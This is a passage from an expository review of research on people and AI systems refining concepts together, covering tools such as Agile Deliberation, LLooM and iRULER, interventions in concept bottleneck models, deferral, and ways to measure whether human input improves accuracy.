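| Manual revision, "healthy food" | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

When people revised definitions with Agile Deliberation, scores were 0.06 and 0.08 higher than with automated decomposition. When they revised manually, scores were 0.04 and 0.01 higher. So human input improved the scores beyond what Gemini achieved by elaborating the definition on its own.

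Wang and colleagues compare each group's improvement over its own starting score, because the groups' members had different ideas of healthy food and their scores were already far apart with the initial description. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation gained 0.10 to finish at 0.58, while manual revision lost 0.03 to finish at 0.79. The higher final score therefore doesn't show that manual revision worked better. For "paid to play", Agile Deliberation gained 0.11 and manual revision gained 0.08.

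Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because a group that starts at 0.82 has much less room to improve. To show why, the next table converts the average precision and recall into approximate numbers of pictures for every 100 that the participants considered healthy.

| "Healthy food" group | Healthy pictures found, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agile Deliberation | 99 → 84 | 201 → 107 |
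| Manual revision | 92 → 79 | 34 → 20 |

The revised definitions were stricter in both groups. The Agile Deliberation group's definitions missed 15 more healthy pictures but avoided 94 false alarms. The manual group's missed 13 more and avoided only 14 false alarms, because Gemini's default definition of healthy food was already close to that group's own. Revising a definition is therefore most useful to people whose concept is unusual. Even after revision, the Agile Deliberation group's classifier was poor, since more than half of the pictures it flagged as healthy were ones the group would have rejected.

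The evidence that Agile Deliberation works better than manual revision is weak. The groups were small, and the tools may have influenced how participants labelled the test pictures. The researchers also tried the finished definitions on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. For "paid to play", manual revision improved F1 by 0.15 and 0.12, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 for Agile Deliberation. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation still did better, improving F1 by 0.05 on both models, while manual revision left it unchanged on one and lowered it by 0.05 on the other.

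The evidence that the system saves effort is stronger. Participants rated the effort needed for a good result at 3.1 with Agile Deliberation and 4.7 with manual revision. They also felt less stressed with Agile Deliberation, and all nine preferred it. But they found it about equally easy to create a comprehensive definition with either tool.

With the search engine, people averaged 7.3 queries and often kept searching for one kind of ambiguity. One participant, for example, kept looking for healthy food served with fried food. With Agile Deliberation, people considered a wider range of issues, such as meals high in carbohydrates and dishes still in preparation. The study didn't test the system's parts separately, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from finding these cases and how much from rewriting the definition automatically.

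### Editing concepts that a model proposes

Agile Deliberation starts with a concept the person has named. LLooM, which Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) present in *Concept Induction*, is for people who have a large collection of texts and don't yet know which concepts they need. It works as follows:

1. A language model picks out quotations from each text and condenses them into short points.
2. The system groups points with similar meanings.
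3. The model looks for patterns within each group. It gives each pattern a name and a question that decides whether a text belongs, such as "Does the text example criticize feminism?"
4. The model applies each question to every text.
5. If many texts match no concept, or only very general ones, the system can repeat the process on those texts.

The person can then edit a concept's name or question, merge two concepts, split one that is too broad, or add their own. After an edit, the model rescores the texts, so the person can see straight away what the new wording covers.

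Lam and colleagues tested how well the automatic part of LLooM, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recovered topics that people had assigned to documents. On summaries of US congressional bills, LLooM found 74% of the topics, compared with 56% for GPT-4 Turbo on its own. On Wikipedia articles, the two did about equally well, at 81% and 82%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have seen the Wikipedia topics in training.

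Two researchers tried LLooM's proposed concepts on data they had already published analyses of. One had studied hostility between political parties in 405 Facebook posts. This analyst found 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts helpful, compared with five of the eight from a standard topic model, which groups texts mainly by similar wording. While reading posts under "Policy-related", the analyst noticed that some blamed a policy for a crisis and created a concept for them. The analyst then remembered research on social distrust and added a concept for that too. Posts that expressed distrust were fairly hostile, but not among the most hostile.

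The second analyst, who had studied research papers on human-computer interaction, added a concept for artificial intelligence. The concept matched a paper that mentioned only "object recognition", which a keyword search for "AI" would have missed.

In both cases, seeing a proposed concept helped an expert think of a better or more specific one. But the first analyst worried that starting from ready-made categories "might affect my judgement". This is the same concern as with criteria drift, except that the influence comes from the model's categories as well as the examples. Two one-hour sessions can't show whether the analysts would have reached different conclusions if they had started without ready-made categories.

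One possible safeguard is to show people the alternatives to each of the model's choices. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that presents an answer as the result of a series of decisions that the user can change. If someone asks whether we should fear death, the first decision might be whether death is the end or a transition to something else. The user can then choose the other option and see what answer it leads to. The 15 participants said this helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore other answers.

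### Getting feedback on a rubric

A rubric is a table that lists criteria and describes what poor, average and good work looks like on each. In *iRULER*, Bai, Cheong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that uses GPT-4.1 to help people write rubrics and then apply them to a text. The tool uses a "rubric of rubrics" to score a draft rubric on whether its criteria suit the task, its levels are distinct and its language is descriptive. The person can ask why the draft received its score, why it didn't receive a higher one and what a better version would look like, and can adopt the suggested version with one click.

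In an experiment, 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student presentations. A language model then scored these rubrics out of 100 against the rubric of rubrics.

| Feedback while writing | Average score of the finished rubrics |
|---|---|
| General comments | 78.4 |
| Scores on each criterion, without explanations | 79.7 |
| iRULER | 86.3 |

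iRULER's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant, and it remained so when the language model judged the rubrics without the rubric of rubrics. People didn't finish faster, and their sense of control was not significantly different.

These scores show that the rubrics were better by the model's standards, which may differ from the person's. iRULER's suggestions are designed to meet the same rubric of rubrics that the researchers used for scoring, so someone could raise their score just by accepting them. Two writing tutors checked the model's scoring of essays and largely agreed with it, but nobody checked its scoring of rubrics. The researchers also didn't test whether the AI, using the finished rubrics, judged work as the people who wrote them would.

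Bai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 48 people improved essays with one of the same three kinds of feedback. Those who received general comments saw no rubric, while the other two groups used a ready-made one. Essays improved by an average of 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with rubric scores but no explanations, and 16.2 with general comments. The difference between iRULER and rubric scores alone was not significant on this measure. This suggests that clear criteria are useful once people have them, but participants couldn't change the rubric.

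Only one study, with six people, covered the full cycle of writing a rubric, applying it to a text and revising it. The participants revised their rubrics about twice on average. One noticed that the criterion for organisation was also leading the AI to correct grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another said that using a new rubric straight away exposed its flaws, but that judging the rubric and the essay at the same time "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

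## Correcting the concepts a model has predicted

A person can correct what the model has recorded about a single picture instead of revising a definition. For example, they can change the entry "fried" for a picture of a roasted potato. This works only if the model reaches its answer through entries that a person can read and change.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that meets this condition. The model consists of two functions. The first, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a list of concepts. The second, f, takes only those concept values and predicts the answer:

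y = f(g(x))

In an intervention, a person replaces one or more of the values from g, and f calculates a new answer from the edited list. The answer depends only on that list because f does not receive the photograph.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used such a model to tell apart two species of sparrow, Le Conte's and Savannah. In one of their illustrations, the model misses a bird's striped chest and names the wrong species, and correcting that concept fixes the answer. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation follows their model. Each concept has a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present), and f multiplies it by a weight. The sum gives the probability of a Savannah sparrow:

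P(Savannah) = 1 / (1 + e^−sum)

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-colored eyebrow | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Warm-colored chest | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Plain sides | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Crested head | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| White throat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Striped chest | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.70 | 1.00 |
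| **Sum** | | | **−0.38** | **1.32** |

The model first gives a 41% probability of a Savannah sparrow, so it answers "Le Conte's". The person sees the stripes and sets "striped chest" to 1. This raises the probability to 79% and changes the answer to "Savannah", even though the entries for the sides and the crest are still wrong.

An intervention can correct the concepts a model has predicted for a picture, but it can't change how much weight f gives each concept. Someone who thinks vegetable tempura is healthy disagrees with the weight f gives to frying, but has no reason to change the entry "fried", because it is true.

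Making the answer depend on named concepts can make a model slightly less accurate. When Koh and colleagues trained models to recognise 200 species of bird, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and an ordinary one 17.5%. But in grading the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

### The first results came without people

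The experiments that made interventions look promising had no human participants. Koh and colleagues wrote a program that replaced the model's concept values with the correct ones from the dataset. The X-ray model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Correcting two of them reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird model also improved substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of concepts.

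The bird result is especially favorable to interventions because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept values, decided by majority vote. If most crows in the dataset had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. Each "correct" value therefore described the bird's species, so supplying it revealed part of the answer. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic for this reason, and because the program never made the mistakes that a human expert would.

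Most of the concept values for the X-rays came from a single radiologist. The researchers took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but wrote that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

### Doctors and blackjack players

Five years later, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues ran two such studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as either a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis. They saw the model's answer and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each value with a slider. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended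 moves. Half could change the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards.

Many participants never used the sliders. Seven of the 12 doctors did, and 23 of the 52 players who could.

The two studies also found opposite effects on agreement with the model. Players agreed with it on 86.7% of the moves where they had changed a concept, and on 77.1% of the others. Doctors agreed with it on 78.1% of the images where they had changed a concept, and on 81.8% of the others.

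The counting method exaggerates agreement after an intervention. Participants who changed concepts counted as agreeing with the model if they chose any answer it had given, while those who changed nothing had only one answer to match. The next table separates the model's first answer from its last.

| | Any of the model's answers | First answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players, concepts changed (60 moves) | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
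| Players, no change | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Doctors, concepts changed (32 images) | 78.1% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Doctors, no change (88 images) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The players' agreement with the model still rose, from 76.7% to 83.3%, but it's unclear whether they changed their minds or changed the model's recommendations. A player who adjusted the sliders until the model recommended the move they already had in mind would count as agreeing with it.

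The model was right on 70% of the skin images. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who didn't intervene trusted it too much and that intervening brought their trust closer to what its accuracy justified. Another explanation is that the doctors mostly used the sliders when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the studies differ because the doctors needed only a second opinion, while players who were unsure of the best move may have followed the model.

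Interventions did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. Doctors who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. In the game study, some players had concepts and sliders but no other aids. When these players had the less accurate of two models, those who intervened chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the more accurate model, those who intervened chose it less often (83.8% compared with 86.6%). These groups were very small, since each version of the game had only 13 players.

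Simply seeing the concepts did seem to help. Players who could see but not change them scored 91.0% with the accurate model and 81.4% with the other, compared with 84.6% and 78.1% for players who saw only the recommended move (one-sided p = 0.042).

Neither study found synergy. The doctors' average of 78.3% was higher than the model's 70%, but they never diagnosed images without it, so they might have done just as well alone. The more accurate blackjack model chose the best move 98.9% of the time in testing, so its players would probably have done better by always following it.

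### Emails and sparrows

The study by Bogani and colleagues was much larger, with 705 participants, and included people who worked without the AI. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people identified sparrows. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback on their answers. The researchers assigned people to one of four conditions:

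- **No support:** the person worked alone.
- **Label only:** the person saw the AI's answer.
- **Fixed concepts:** the person also saw which of six concepts the AI had detected.
- **Interactive concepts:** the person could also switch each concept on or off and see whether the AI's answer changed.

The researchers chose each person's ten items so that the AI was right on exactly eight. Working alone, the AI was therefore 80% accurate in both experiments.

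| Condition | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Interactive concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy on emails compared with no support, but only the two with concepts did so on sparrows. The three kinds did not differ significantly from one another in either experiment, so the study doesn't establish that changing concepts works better than looking at them.

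The no-support figure for sparrows may be slightly too high. The researchers excluded 196 people from that experiment for failing an attention check, and 130 of them were working without support. Those who remained in the no-support group may have been unusually careful, which would make the AI's help look less useful than it was.

People used the interactive version much as its designers intended. They switched 33% of the sparrow concepts that the AI had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. An email's "operational tone" is harder to judge than whether a bird has stripes. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails.

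Switching concepts was associated with better answers for sparrows but not for emails. People identified 88% of the sparrows correctly when they had switched at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

About a third of the people with interactive concepts never switched any. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than label-only support (p = 0.049) but still not significantly better than fixed concepts.

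Self-selection may affect this comparison, because people who try out the controls may be more motivated and might have done better in any condition. The label-only group had no controls, so there was no way to identify and exclude the people who would have ignored them. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails.

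The reply is only partly convincing, because the exclusion improved the results for emails too. For emails, the interactive group's odds of a right answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people who had no support. For sparrows, they rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times. Motivation may also matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

Among people who used the controls, the odds of a right answer were nearly three times as high on sparrows where they had switched a concept as on the other sparrows. This is better evidence because differences in motivation between people can't easily explain it, although people may have used the controls on the pictures they examined most closely.

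### Did the pairs beat the AI?

By the earlier formula, a pair beats an AI that is right 80% of the time only if the repair rate is more than four times the spoil rate. In the interactive sparrow condition, people were right on 60% of the pictures that the AI got wrong and on 89% of those it got right:

0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.83

They therefore repaired 60% of its errors and spoiled 11% of its right answers. Bogani and colleagues don't give a repair rate for the other two conditions, but it can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the accuracy on pictures the AI got right. With label-only support, for example, the rate is (0.79 − 0.80 × 0.85) / 0.20 = 0.55. Because the published percentages are rounded, the two rates marked "about" could be off by four or five points.

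| Sparrow condition | Repair rate | Spoil rate | Ratio | Difference from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | about 55% | 15% | 3.7 | −1 point |
| Fixed concepts | about 50% | 10% | 5.0 | +2 points |
| Interactive concepts | 60% | 11% | 5.5 | +3 points |
| Interactive, only people who switched concepts | 65% | 9% | 7.2 | +6 points |

Both conditions with concepts therefore did slightly better than the AI alone and clearly better than people alone, as synergy requires. Most of the advantage over label-only support came from people rejecting fewer of the AI's correct answers, possibly because they could see why it had named a species.

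But the study did not test whether any group differed from the AI alone, only whether the groups differed from one another. A gain of 3 points amounts to fewer than 30 extra right answers out of 860. The repair rates depend on four pictures, the only ones in the pool that the AI got wrong, and a different four could easily have turned the gain into a loss.

People could also have contributed much more, since by the same calculation, people without support were right on about 69% of the pictures the AI got wrong. Always choosing correctly between their answers and the AI's would have given an accuracy of about 94%. Seeing the AI's wrong answer seems to have led some people to abandon a right one, and the concepts did not fully prevent this. However, the differences in accuracy on these pictures were not statistically significant.

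For emails, people with any of the three kinds of support were more accurate than the AI alone, but only because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 80%. The same model was right on 92.3% of the full set of test emails, where the repair rate would have to be more than 12 times the spoil rate for the pair to beat the AI. With fixed concepts, people repaired 68% of the AI's errors and spoiled about 13% of its right answers, a ratio of about 5. At those rates, the pair would score about 85% on the full set, roughly 7 points below the AI alone. The experiment used harder emails than usual, so people might spoil fewer right answers in practice, but they would have to spoil less than half as many for the pair to beat the AI. The sparrow model doesn't have this problem, since its accuracy in testing was 81.4%.

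### Why better concept values may not improve the answer

In most parts of the study by Furby and colleagues, people's interventions made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers usually stayed as accurate as before or got worse. The exception was the less accurate blackjack model.

One reason is that many interventions weren't meant as corrections. The researchers classed a change as a correction if the person moved a slider once, to or near one end of the scale. Only 48 of the doctors' 93 changes and 83 of the players' 243 met this definition. In the rest, people seemed to be testing how the model would react or expressing doubt. The model's answer halfway through such a test is not its best estimate.

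The model may also give a concept much less weight than the person does. Suppose someone looking at the sparrow in the first example thinks the crest is the best clue. They correctly change "crested head" from −0.4 to 1, but the model gives the concept a weight of only 0.2. The probability of a Savannah sparrow rises from 41% to 48%, and the model still answers "Le Conte's". In the dermatology study, only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

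In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) asked people which concepts they would use to identify the birds in 900 images. People differed in which concepts they chose and how many, and they tended to favor concepts that reveal relatively little about the species. The researchers' model needed only 6 of the 28 available concepts to reach its best accuracy. It selected them as a set, so it could leave out a bird's wing color if the belly color already supplied the same information. A person who corrects the concepts they find natural may therefore be correcting ones that hardly affect the model's answer.

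*Foundations of Interpretable Models* by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) turns this into a definition. A model is interpretable to a person if translating its answer into the person's terms always gives the same result as translating its inputs into those terms and letting the person reason from them. With the corrected crest, the results differ. The person concludes "Savannah" and the model "Le Conte's", even though they agree about what "crested head" means and whether this bird has one. By this definition, readable concepts aren't enough to make a model interpretable.

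Correct values can also fail to help because the concepts don't contain the information the model lacks. When Bogani and colleagues replaced the predicted concept values in their email model with the dataset's own, accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 93%. Even perfect corrections would have helped little overall, which may explain why switching concepts didn't improve people's answers. The sparrow model reached 100% with the dataset's values, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had picked six concepts that differ between the two species, and the dataset gives every bird of a species the same values.

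### Uncertain corrections and hidden information

People can also be wrong or unsure about a concept. A bird's tail may be behind a branch, and a doctor may be unable to tell whether an X-ray shows a lesion. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the person enters a probability instead of a definite yes or no. The study simulated such answers for chest X-rays and for pictures of handwritten digits that the model had to add up. Models trained only on definite values lost much of the benefit of interventions, even when the simulated person was only slightly unsure.

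Training the models on uncertain values made them better at handling uncertain corrections, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful. The people who labelled the standard bird dataset marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and researchers have to choose a probability for each word. Collins and colleagues found that this choice affects how well interventions work.

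A concept value can also carry information that its name doesn't reveal, which researchers call leakage. It can arise when both parts of the model are trained together to minimise a combined error:

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is small, the first part of the model can improve the answer by encoding extra information in the concept values. For example, a value of 0.62 for "white throat" might mean a white throat and a photo probably taken in a marsh, while 0.58 might mean the photo was probably taken in a wood. A person who correctly sets the value to 1 also erases the information about where the photo was taken.

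This would explain why one X-ray model in the original experiments, which Koh and colleagues trained with λ = 0.01, gave slightly worse answers when its concept values were replaced with the correct ones. Training the two parts separately avoids the problem, because the second part then learns only from correct concept values. The separately trained X-ray model did best once all ten concepts had been corrected, but slightly worse than the others with no corrections. So the best design depends on how often people will correct the model's concepts.

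### Models that decide when to ask

In all these experiments, people had to notice for themselves that a concept was wrong. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a model that can either make a prediction or defer to a person, for each concept and for the final answer. The model learns from examples of the person's answers, including wrong ones, to estimate when the person is more likely than it is to be right.

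The training penalises each wrong value by 1 and adds a cost λ whenever the model defers. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the previous formula.) The lowest expected penalty comes from deferring only when

P(model wrong) > P(person wrong) + λ

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bird's striped chest and the person has a 10% chance. If λ is 0.05, the model should ask the person, because 0.30 is greater than 0.10 + 0.05. If the person's chance of error is 28%, the model should rely on its own prediction, even though the person is slightly more accurate, because 0.30 is less than 0.28 + 0.05. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, their practical training method leads to the same decisions as this ideal rule.

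The tests used existing datasets with recorded or simulated human answers, so nobody used the system live. One test used everyday images and a set of concepts that couldn't distinguish, for example, a deer from a cat. Correcting the concepts can't fix such a case, so the person has to supply the final answer.

| What the model could defer | Accuracy when deferring was free |
|---|---|
| Concepts only | 90.7% |
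| Final answer only | 91.9% |
| Both | 98.4% |

With both options, the model still gave the final answer itself 82% of the time. When the penalty for deferring was high, it rarely deferred, and its accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as that of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

In a test on bird photographs, the simulated person's mistakes about concepts were based on how sure the original labellers had been. Letting the model defer concepts to this person did not change the accuracy of the final answer. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that asking about concepts has no advantage when the person may get them wrong. That seems too general, because by their own rule it is still worth asking a fallible person about concepts on which the model is less reliable.

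In one of their examples, the model asked about only 5 of its 112 concepts, including the underparts and back, for a picture of a sparrow partly hidden by grass. Not all the simulated answers were correct, but they corrected the model's prediction of the species.

The rule treats each concept separately and doesn't account for how much it affects the answer. In the first sparrow example, it might lead to a question about the crest, which has a weight of 0.2, and not one about the stripes, which have a weight of 1. It also treats questions about concepts and questions about the species as equally difficult, although most people would find it easier to say whether a chest is striped than to name the species.

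A system like this might still have helped in the sparrow experiment, where people left two thirds of the wrong concept values unchanged. But it could also make people less careful about the concepts it doesn't ask about, so that they miss errors the model made with high confidence. This would be the opposite of what happened in Zheng and colleagues' study of clarifying questions, where people overlooked more faults in the part of a decision they had already been asked about.

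## How to measure whether human input helped

Several of the studies described so far couldn't show whether human input had helped. Some never tested the AI alone, some had too few participants, and some scored the system against labels that people gave after using it. Experimenters can avoid most of these problems, but only if they plan for them before collecting data.

### Choosing the baselines

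Testing for synergy requires scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the pair, on the same or equivalent items. Few experiments test the AI alone, so the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had much less evidence on synergy than on human augmentation.

Even with all three scores, a weak AI baseline can make it look as if there is synergy when there isn't. Suppose a person sorts 70% of the photographs correctly, an AI with a one-line prompt sorts 80%, and the pair sorts 86%. If a fuller prompt would have brought the AI alone to 88%, the person was only making up for a poor prompt.

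An outdated model causes a different problem. If a newer model sorts 90% correctly alone, the synergy with the old model was real, but nobody choosing a system today should prefer the old pair. The person might also do better with the new model, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole experiment, not just replace the model's solo score. Even in a continually updated meta-analysis, like the one by Vaccaro and colleagues, the older experiments still reflect the models they used.

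The AI-alone condition should use a current model and a prompt that the experimenter has refined on separate items. The Agile Deliberation study had a useful baseline of this kind, a definition that the model elaborated without human feedback. For a fair comparison, people working alone should have their usual tools, such as a search engine, and as much time as the human-AI pair.

Another error is to pick the better of the two members after seeing their scores. This biases the comparison against the pair, because chance tends to inflate the higher score. If the person and the AI both have a true accuracy of 75% and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the higher estimate averages about 76.7%. It is safer to compare the pair with each member separately and to claim synergy only if the pair beats both.

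Ferrario and colleagues point out that measuring synergy requires a record of the interaction, including the person's answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. The same record gives the repair and spoil rates. But asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer may make them reluctant to change their minds, so a separate group could supply the unaided answers.

### When the person's labels move

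When the person's labels are the answer key, the score can rise because the system learned the person's concept or because the person adopted the system's. In the earlier invented example, the AI flags 60 of 200 photographs as healthy. The person counts 40 as healthy, including 30 of the AI's 60, so the AI's F1 is 0.60.

The person then works with the system for an hour and labels the photographs again. They now accept 15 of the AI's 30 false alarms, and they reject 5 of the 10 healthy pictures it had missed. By the new labels, 50 photographs are healthy and the AI flagged 45 of them:

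precision = 45/60 = 0.75

recall = 45/50 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82

F1 has risen by 0.22 because the labels changed, even though the AI still gives the same answers. An experimenter who kept the original AI and the original labels can detect this by scoring both versions of the AI against both sets of labels.

| What changed | Original AI, early labels | Original AI, late labels | Revised AI, early labels | Revised AI, late labels |
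|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's labels | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Only the AI | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A study that reported only the first and last scores would find the same improvement in both cases.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, which used 200 quotations about health and vaccination in New York, some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority decided which themes applied.

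GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when its labels were compared with those of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when the same labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. With suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, the corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.79. The suggestions could also have changed a researcher's conclusions. People who worked without suggestions applied the label "Basing decisions on data", a reason for getting vaccinated, to only 4 quotations, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19.

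The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed, and unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, so these results don't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. But the higher F1 isn't evidence that GPT-4 was good at the task, because its suggestions had influenced the labels it was scored against.

A better design collects labels before the person uses the system, right afterwards and some weeks later, always with the AI's answers hidden. If the last labels return to the first ones, the system's influence was temporary. If the change lasts, it could be a considered revision or a lasting effect of the AI's suggestions. A comparison group that spends the same time on the same pictures without the AI can help distinguish the two. If their labels change in the same way, looking at the pictures was probably enough to cause the change.

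Early labels aren't always the best ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective some texts were and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. Some convergence was likely because the set included texts on which they had at first disagreed strongly, but the result fits the idea that people can settle on a clearer concept with practice.

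### The ceiling set by inconsistent labels

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses "concept evolution" to mean changes in a person's idea of a category that can make their labels inconsistent. In a test Amershi described in a keynote talk (2016), nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times.

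An AI can't be expected to agree perfectly with labels like these, but 82% isn't the ceiling either. Suppose a person has a settled concept and applies it correctly with probability q each time, and slips on one occasion are independent of slips on the other. With two possible labels, the person's two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

self-agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If self-agreement is 82%, q is 0.90. An AI that applied the person's concept perfectly would agree with either set of labels 90% of the time. A copy of the person's earlier labels would agree with the later ones only 82% of the time, because the earlier labels contain slips too. So an AI can agree with a person more often than the person agrees with their own earlier labels.

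The F1 ceiling is lower when few photographs belong in the category. The table assumes that 20% of the photographs are healthy by the person's settled concept and that slips are equally common for healthy and unhealthy food.

| Self-agreement | Highest expected accuracy | Highest expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.88 |
| 82% | 90% | 0.78 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.64 |

With 200 photographs and q = 0.90, the person labels 36 of the 40 healthy ones correctly but also labels 16 of the 160 unhealthy ones as healthy. A perfect AI would flag all 40 healthy photographs and no others, yet its recall measured against the person's labels would be 36/52, or 0.69. An F1 of 0.70 could therefore be close to the best possible score for one person and well short of it for another.

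One of the calculation's two assumptions is that slips are independent. If the person makes the same mistake both times, self-agreement makes their labels look more accurate than they are. But as long as being right once doesn't make the person less likely to be right again, self-agreement must be at least q², so their accuracy q can't exceed √0.82, or about 0.91. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses this inequality to put an upper limit on the average accuracy of several annotators, and it also applies to one person's repeated labels.

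The other assumption is that the person's concept stays the same. If the person made no slips but changed their concept, an AI that matched the new concept would score 100% on the new labels and 82% on the old ones. Changes like this probably explain some of the experts' inconsistency, because six of the nine experts' labels shifted significantly in one direction.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, also found a pattern in how one expert's labels changed. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role, then repeated the task months later. The divisions were in much the same places, but the labels differed. They followed a similar sequence both times, but each label started a step earlier or later.

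To separate slips from a changing concept, an experimenter can show some pictures again within a few days and others after several weeks. Disagreement between a person's answers over a few days mostly reflects slips, although people may remember their earlier answers. Any extra disagreement after several weeks suggests that the concept has changed.

Labelling each item more than once can also raise the maximum accuracy of the labels. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, estimated that a single annotator was right 78% of the time, and that two annotators who agreed were right almost 92% of the time. The released labels combined both cases and could be at most about 89% accurate.

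In the photograph example, two matching labels from the same person would be right about 99% of the time if slips were independent. Photographs with conflicting labels should stay in the test, since they are probably the borderline cases where concept alignment matters most. The person can look at them again more slowly and choose a final label.

### Three ways to measure concept alignment

The most direct measure is agreement on labels, because it tests what the AI would do with the person's photographs. But it depends on which pictures are in the test, and an AI can choose the right label for the wrong reason. A high score also doesn't show that the AI has learned anything about this particular person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could predict individuals' answers to personality questionnaires. Many predictions stayed close to the population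 average, and their average error could be low even when they reflected little about the individual.

An AI with a typical concept of healthy food will agree with a person with typical views. One check is to score an AI taught by one person, Ann, against both her labels and those of another person, Ben. If it matches both equally well, it probably hasn't learned what is distinctive about Ann's concept.

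A second approach looks at how the AI relates concepts to one another. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compares a model's uncertainty with a human hierarchy, in which specific concepts such as "orchid" belong to broader ones such as "flower". The method adds up the model's probabilities for the specific concepts within each broader one to get the broader concept's probability. In this invented example, two models classify a picture of a grain bowl.

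| Concept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grain bowl | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Green salad | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Ice-cream sundae | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| **Grain and vegetable dishes (first two combined)** | **0.90** | **0.55** |

Both models choose "grain bowl", so they match the person's label equally well. Model A's uncertainty is mainly between two similar dishes, so most of it disappears at the broader level. Model B may be relying on the shape of the bowl.

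Boggust and colleagues define three measures for a whole dataset. Abstraction match is how much of a model's confusion disappears one level up in a human concept hierarchy, concept co-confusion is how often the model confuses particular concepts, and subgraph preference shows which parts of the hierarchy it favors. When they tested an image classifier, most of its mistakes didn't fit the hierarchy. The classifier had learned to separate pictures by visual features such as color, while the hierarchy was based on biology and use.

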